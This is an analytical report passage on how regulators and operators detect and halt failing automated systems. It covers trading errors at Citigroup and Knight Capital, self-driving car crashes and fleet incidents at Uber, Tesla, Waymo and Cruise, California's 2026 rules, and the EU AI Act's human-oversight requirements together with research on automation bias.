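Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timing of parts of the error to the second.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

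The trader checked the value before going on, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1 for the real one. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the figure the trader expected except for the minus sign.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom and gave no figure, again because of the missing data. Some warnings concerned hard limits, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which concerned soft limits, with one click. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

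Citigroup also had people whose job was to catch such errors. The desk that normally monitored these trades had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of staff leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and checking newswires for the cause. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out most of the relevant alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later.

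The trader found the error by chance at 9:07, on a screen opened to check a colleague's work, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Meanwhile, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Detecting the error took about ten of the 14 minutes. The damage stayed fairly small partly because the trading program was spreading the sale over the whole day.

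| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 8:01 a.m., automated emails | 8:56 a.m., pop-up |
| First faulty trades | 9:30 a.m. | from 8:56:40 a.m. |
| Staff notice a problem | At the opening | 9:07 a.m. |
| Halt | About 10:15 a.m. | 9:10:30 a.m. |
| First formal legal step | October 16, 2013: SEC order | July 14, 2022: PRA orders an outside review |
| Final decision | October 16, 2013 | May 17, 2024 |
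| Firm's loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Penalties | $12 million | £61.6 million |

### The duties each firm breached

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this kind of error. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that is wrong in price or size or looks like a duplicate. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

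Knight had no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The SEC found that both gaps broke the rule, as did the lack of procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. It also found the chief executive's certificate defective, because it confirmed that Knight had "processes" to comply but not that it complied. Knight settled 14 months after the error, without admitting or denying the findings.

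The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standards"), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Its best-known requirement is a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at trading venues. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, explained in 2017 that firms do not need a single button for this, so long as they can cancel the orders immediately.

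A kill function alone would have done little for either firm. Citigroup's trader took ten minutes to notice the error. At Knight, cancelling the orders already sent would have left the router free to send more. RTS 6 also requires arrangements for shutting down the program, and an automatic throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. The throttle would have suited Knight's fault exactly, but RTS 6 came years later and in another jurisdiction.

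Both UK regulators relied on broad duties to act with skill and care, to control risks effectively, and to have trading limits that keep erroneous orders out of the market. Neither accused Citigroup of lacking a kill function. They fined it two years after the error. The FCA started with 15% of the £480.8 million in revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, which came to £72.1 million. It cut that by 45%, partly because Citigroup had improved its controls and faced a second fine from the PRA, and then by 30% for settling early, leaving £27.8 million. The PRA fined Citigroup a further £33.9 million.

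Liability was easy to establish because the breach was having inadequate controls. Regulators did not have to prove what moved the market, whereas investors suing Navinder Sarao would have had to. The FCA wrote only that the sale "coincided" with the fall in European shares. But this kind of liability does not compensate anyone. The SEC found that Knight's trades had given some investors worse prices and others better ones, yet the $12 million penalty went to the US Treasury. The UK notices do not order compensation either.

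### Why hard limits work better than warnings

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times the sale the London trader intended and less than 1% of the one the trader entered. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup installed a hard limit in London on May 13, 2022, 11 days after the error.

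Even without that limit, Citigroup's automatic checks blocked or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, although some of these had already begun to trade. The pop-up warnings did not stop any orders, and habit may be part of the reason. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, when a trader closed a similar pop-up and later said that traders saw it frequently.

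By a rough calculation, a hard firm-wide limit of $100 million on positions could have cut Knight's loss from $460 million to about $7 million. The firm's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second if they grew steadily. At that rate, the limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. The loss estimate assumes that losses grew in proportion to positions.

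Citigroup's record shows that hard limits also have weaknesses. In London, it had a hard limit on each order, but at $2 billion this was too high to stop most of them. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. Traders in another part of the business made 985 changes to a maximum trade size between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, though only 31 of these raised it. In 2021, a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months, until an exchange spotted Citigroup sending it about 600 orders a second.

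A hard limit on order size can itself cause a loss. In May 2018 a Citigroup desk meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same time. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase and sent part of it again, but did not see until too late that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. Firms therefore need to test what happens after a limit blocks an order. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them.

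### Whether fines make firms build the limits

The main argument for fines is that firms build hard limits because they expect to pay for failures. Suppose a limit costs $1 million a year and removes a 2% annual chance of an error like Citigroup's. If the firm counts only the $48 million trading loss, the limit saves it an average of $960,000 a year, slightly less than the limit costs. If it also expects the UK fines of roughly $78 million, the average saving rises to about $2.5 million a year, and the limit is worth building.

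On this reasoning, fines matter most when a firm's own loss is small compared with the harm it could do to others. Knight's fine added little to its incentives because it was less than 3% of a trading loss that had already left the firm short of capital.

Citigroup had plenty of warning that failures would be expensive. The PRA fined it and related companies £43.9 million in 2019 for poor systems and controls, and criticised its controls again in 2020 and 2021. In August 2020, the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of hard and soft limits on large trades, and Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking how traders in its London-run region overrode soft limits. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors raised in those years, but it missed a limit that its New York desk already used and that would have cost little to add. This suggests that Citigroup failed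 to act because it had not noticed the gap, which a larger fine would not have revealed.

Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier error. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send faulty orders.

Supporters of fines can fairly reply that deterrence had hardly been tried. Knight's case was the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). Citigroup's was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. Before those cases, a firm had little basis to estimate what a breach would cost. Citigroup's desk also introduced its New York limit nine months after Knight's error, though the regulators do not explain why.

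RTS 6 requires maximum order values, and Citigroup had one for each order but none for the basket as a whole. Detailed rules did not expose this gap either. Finding a gap like that takes someone who examines the whole system, so routine supervision matters at least as much as the size of the eventual fine.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

European regulators have recently increased their supervision. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) checked a sample of trading firms against RTS 6. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirms that the FCA then required two of them to give formal assurances of improvement. In February 2026, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gave national regulators more detailed, non-binding guidance on pre-trade controls. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces the briefing to an EU-wide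 review that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, where Citigroup made its mistaken sale.

Recent penalties in the United States have been small. TD Securities settled for $85,000 over inadequate controls from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. Until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for reviewing how traders overrode soft limits, the same weakness that Citigroup's auditors had found in 2020. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined GTS Securities $100,000 for price limits that were too loose, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders*.

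In the earlier example, where the chance of an error was 2% a year, a fine of $85,000 would add $1,700 a year to the value of a limit that costs $1 million. Small fines may still deter firms if they are frequent, or if firms fear for their reputations. But GRIP's *Enforcement Watch* (2026) reported in May that the SEC had signalled it would retreat from aggressive enforcement and focus on cases involving actual harm and individual wrongdoers. The SEC might then not act against a firm with a missing limit until an error had happened.

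## Automated cars: blame on the human driver, and orders to clear the streets

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake, while Citigroup's trader took ten minutes and still limited the damage. In fatal crashes in Arizona and Florida, the person at the wheel was looking away from the road, and prosecutors and a jury had to decide how much to blame the company behind the technology. Some companies now run fleets with nobody at the wheel, so a city may need to move dozens of cars at once.

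### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, had Uber's own software and sensors, including radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and published the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

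| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software changes its classification repeatedly, ending with "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognizes an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
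| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

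Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but the software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe the alarm came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond.

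Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, and the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group got a similar result on a test track.

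### One conviction

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state a week later, on March 26. Arizona had not required companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, so it had little information of its own to act on.

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, LAist reported. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided the blame. Federal law bars NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits, so the agency's findings could not have decided the matter.

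In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" to name the way people blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A newspaper column republished as Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the Uber operator, the control room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet.

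Vasquez could have braked at any time, but her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. In a police test at the same hour of night, an officer in the driver's seat could see a pedestrian dressed like the victim from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone. If so, that would shift some blame to Uber, but she still would not have been watching the road.

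Even so, Uber had made inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Yet managers checked the in-car video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times under automated control. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

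Elish's idea therefore only partly fits the Tempe case. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, but she was the only person convicted for a death to which her employer had also contributed. Criminal courts are poorly suited to dividing blame because they have to decide each defendant's guilt separately. Streaming records and a video of the driver's face are also much easier to present to a jury than a company's poor safety culture.

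### How a Florida jury divided the blame

A civil jury can split responsibility by percentage, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

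McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled separately with the victims. Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and went to trial. CBT News reports that the company blamed McGee alone and denied that the car was defective. The company also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The victims' lawyers argued that the technology had failed and that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what it could do.

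The jury could blame both McGee and Tesla because they had different duties. McGee, the driver, had to watch the road. Tesla had to sell a reasonably safe product, designed to allow for mistakes that drivers predictably make, and warn buyers of its limits. Each failure could also be a factual cause of the crash. An attentive driver would have braked, and the victims argued that a better-designed system would have kept McGee attentive or stopped the car.

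In August 2025 the jury put Tesla's share at 33% and total compensatory damages at about $129 million, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The calculation is simple:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks Tesla's compensatory damages down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

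McGee was responsible for the remaining 67% of the compensatory damages, roughly $86 million. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006, so the victims cannot collect that money from Tesla. Under the older rule, Tesla might have had to pay the full $129 million. Few drivers have $86 million, so the choice of rule largely determines whether the manufacturer or the victim bears the shortfall. The same choice arises when several companies share the blame for one software failure.

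Tesla also argued that a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages it owed. Three times $42.6 million is about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers said the limit was three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, or $387 million, so the punitive award could stand in full.

District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and on July 9 several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at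 least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. It lists the appeal as pending, so what Tesla will pay is still uncertain more than seven years after the crash.

A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But the jury's percentages compare how much each party contributed to the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A manufacturer that knowingly sold a dangerous product could still get the smaller share of the blame if the driver was extremely careless. The foundation's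 other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more. If the appeals court accepts it, Tesla would no longer owe the $200 million in punitive damages, though its 33% share of the blame could stand.

### When Waymo's cars all asked for help

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates taxis with no driver inside. Its remote employees mostly answer queries that the cars send when the software has low confidence in its assessment. They do not watch each car continuously, whereas Vasquez was supposed to watch hers.

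On December 20, 2025, much of San Francisco lost power. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start at about 1:09 p.m. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

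The cars had instructions to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed the replies and added to the congestion.

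Such a queue can grow quickly. On a normal day, a hypothetical company's cars send 20 questions a minute, and each takes an employee 30 seconds to answer. Ten employees could keep up, but the company has 20 on duty, who can answer 40 questions a minute. A power cut then raises the rate to 100 questions a minute. The backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The company would need 50 employees to keep up, five times as many as it needs on a normal day.

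The spare capacity fails because the cars' requests for help are not independent. Normally one car needs help getting past a delivery van while hundreds of others drive on, but in a power cut many need help at once. Stanford CIS noted that some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, and that clearing them may be difficult if remote staff treat each one separately. This is close to a cascade, since each stopped car can cause the next to stop.

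Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The distinction is useful, though a company can also reduce the load on its staff by changing the software. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo had promised to do this. If the cars send fewer requests to staff, humans also check fewer of their decisions, so the update needs testing in the conditions that caused the trouble. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees a need for rules on remote operation.

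Ha's *Waymo suspends service in San Francisco as robotaxis stall during blackout* (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company said that most active trips had finished before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. A kill switch that stopped every car where it was would have made the jam worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and warned of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake or during a fire. Halting a fleet effectively includes getting the cars out of the way, which may require the same staff and communications that have just failed.

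### California's two-minute rule

California had already passed a law, AB 1777, to give emergency services more control over driverless cars. The governor signed it in September 2024, but its main duties did not begin until July 1, 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these cars, completed the detailed rules in April 2026.

Under the new system, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent because the driving was dangerous. Assemblymember Phil Ting's office (2024), which promoted the law, said the notices would help the DMV track safety and adjust permits. But Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported criticism that the law does not specify consequences for a company that receives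 a notice or fails to report one. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company anyway. The notices will matter if the DMV uses them to restrict a permit.

In an emergency, the law lets emergency officials send the manufacturer a geofencing message, which marks an area on a map that its cars must leave or avoid. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to comply, but sets no deadline for all the cars to be out of the area.

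According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters complained that an earlier draft went further than the law, and the DMV changed the rule's text to match the law's duty to "issue direction". The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside the area must exit, and that violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. Still, the two-minute limit covers only delivering the order, and carrying it out takes as long as the traffic allows.

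There is a reasonable case for leaving out a fixed deadline. A car boxed in by fire engines cannot leave in two minutes, and a company afraid of a penalty might send its cars through a crowd. The DMV could instead require companies to report how long each evacuation took, and it could set a target once it had some experience.

Cities also have to prepare, because manufacturers have 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the necessary information after an official gives notice of plans to use the messages. A fire chief who first gives notice on the day of a fire may have to rely on the telephone. The rules require companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to have remote staff who can immobilize a car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs. The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to queries sent by the cars.

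These tools work better for a fire in one building than for a blackout across a city. Cars can drive around one closed street, but the December blackout caused problems across San Francisco. A car stopped at an intersection with no working traffic lights, waiting for a human to respond, might not have been able to obey an order to leave. The rules also require a backup communications network and a plan for losing the connection, which are probably more useful in a blackout than the two-minute limit.

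### The 22 days before California suspended Cruise

Removing an unsafe fleet altogether has taken much longer. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as its software was designed to do after some collisions, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, on October 24.

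The DMV could already suspend a permit immediately, but at first it lacked evidence. By the DMV's account, the video that Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped. Officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. They spent 11 days obtaining the evidence and another 11 deciding what to do. Cruise said at the time that it had shown them everything. Lawyers Cruise later hired concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

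Uber and Waymo had stopped their own fleets within about a day, before any official order. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road in California until the DMV's decision stopped them. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service in the rest of the country.

The 2026 rules could shorten both halves of that delay. If the DMV suspects an imminent hazard, it can demand video and other information on a shorter deadline, though the rules do not specify a number of hours. Instead of suspending the whole fleet, it can also immediately limit the number of cars, their hours or their area, or require a person in each car. Officials may be quicker to order a limited measure because a mistake would cost the company less. The difference is similar to that between seizing the Chicago warehouse's poultry and closing the entire warehouse.

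The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before suspending a permit. It can skip the notice if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the suspension stays in force in the meantime. The Supreme Court accepted a longer wait, of up to 90 days, for the suspended bank official.

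Even with faster powers, regulators still depend on companies for honest information, since the manufacturer holds the video and sensor data. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month.

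## The EU AI Act: required human oversight and the power to withdraw a system

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It requires human oversight of AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and it lets officials take a dangerous system off the market. Uber's test car in Tempe also had a human overseer, who looked up only about a second before the impact. The Act's safeguards therefore depend on whether overseers can do their job and how soon officials can act when overseers fail.

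### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some have uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Others are safety components of products that need safety checks by an outside body, such as medical devices and lifts.

Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

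- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

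The words "in a safe state" matter because a stopped machine can itself be a hazard, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Article 14 does not specify how quickly the system must stop. The EU's rules for trading firms are stricter, since a firm must be able to cancel its orders immediately.

The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it only requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. People can still give in to a bias they know about.

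Article 14 adds a second check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten. A single reviewer lets 100 through, while two reviewers whose mistakes are independent let through only ten. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, all 100 get through. A large exception lets police, border and asylum authorities skip the second check where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can lead these authorities to arrest someone.

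### Who owes which duty, and from when

Before selling the system, the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, as summarised in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the deployer must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

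Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to inform the developer and the authorities. This is probably the quickest way to stop a system under the Act, because deployers already control the system and do not have to wait for an order.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

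| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Incident reporting, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the listed uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting Article 14. The exemption may discourage improvements, since a developer that rebuilds the controls to make the system easier to stop might bring the entire system under the Act.

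### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged the premise of such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and compared what they ask of people with research on how people use algorithms. People often cannot judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections can make decisions worse. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting vendors, and the agencies that chose the systems, shift blame to the people overseeing them. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review.

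People can defer to a machine even after seeing it perform badly. In an early and much-cited experiment, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participants had entered by, and all 26 followed it.

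The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites the study as evidence that every participant followed a robot that had malfunctioned, but only half of them, 13 people, had seen it malfunction. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). Following it was also not obviously foolish, since the participants could not know whether the back exit was worse. The study shows that one visible failure may not be enough to break people's trust, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often people keep trusting a robot after seeing it fail.

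Larger and more recent experiments come closer to the work Article 14 describes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, reports a test of oversight that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. An individual reviewer may have little chance of spotting such bias, because it shows up across many decisions, each of which can look reasonable.

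*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025), reports a trial of whether training helps doctors catch errors in AI advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample is small and the patients were fictional, but the result bears directly on Article 14, because physicians who knew about the danger and had about 12 minutes for each case still missed many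 of the errors.

Some evidence challenges the idea that people are especially inclined to defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is less reassuring for Article 14, because an overseer who follows a bad algorithm as readily as a bad expert still lets the mistake through.

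People also struggle to stay attentive when they watch a machine that runs continuously. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor their instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they were too disengaged to recover. The operator in Tempe had the same kind of task, and psychologists have long known that people do it badly.

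### Which kinds of oversight can keep up

Some oversight arrangements give the person much more to do than others. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify them using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. This is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. The researchers count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and they do not count an emergency stop as a result.

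In what they call trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine finish or stop it, and the output is the same whoever is watching. In endpoint action, the person answers exactly one question, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, the person answers several questions, perhaps without any fixed limit. For example, a route planner might offer the driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), let the driver choose from a list (endpoint action), or work out the journey with the driver step by step (involved interaction). Working in steps can also make a choice manageable, because twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2^20 routes, which would otherwise be a list of more than a million.

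Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring is not the "effective" oversight that Article 14 requires. They recommend involved interaction where possible, which gives the person more influence and leaves a record of the machine's queries. But their model treats every answer as instantaneous. It also puts a person who must approve or reject each action in the same category as one who only watches, although the machine waits only for the person who approves. In fast systems, whether the machine waits matters more than how many queries it makes.

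To estimate the effect of time roughly, suppose a recruitment system can process 600 applications a minute, a person needs 30 seconds to answer a question, and a monitor takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the system.

| Arrangement | Applications per hour | Faulty decisions before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| One person watches and the system does not wait | 36,000 | 3,000 |
| One person approves every decision | 120 | None, if the person catches the first error |
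| One person answers ten questions per decision | 12 | None, if the person catches the first error |

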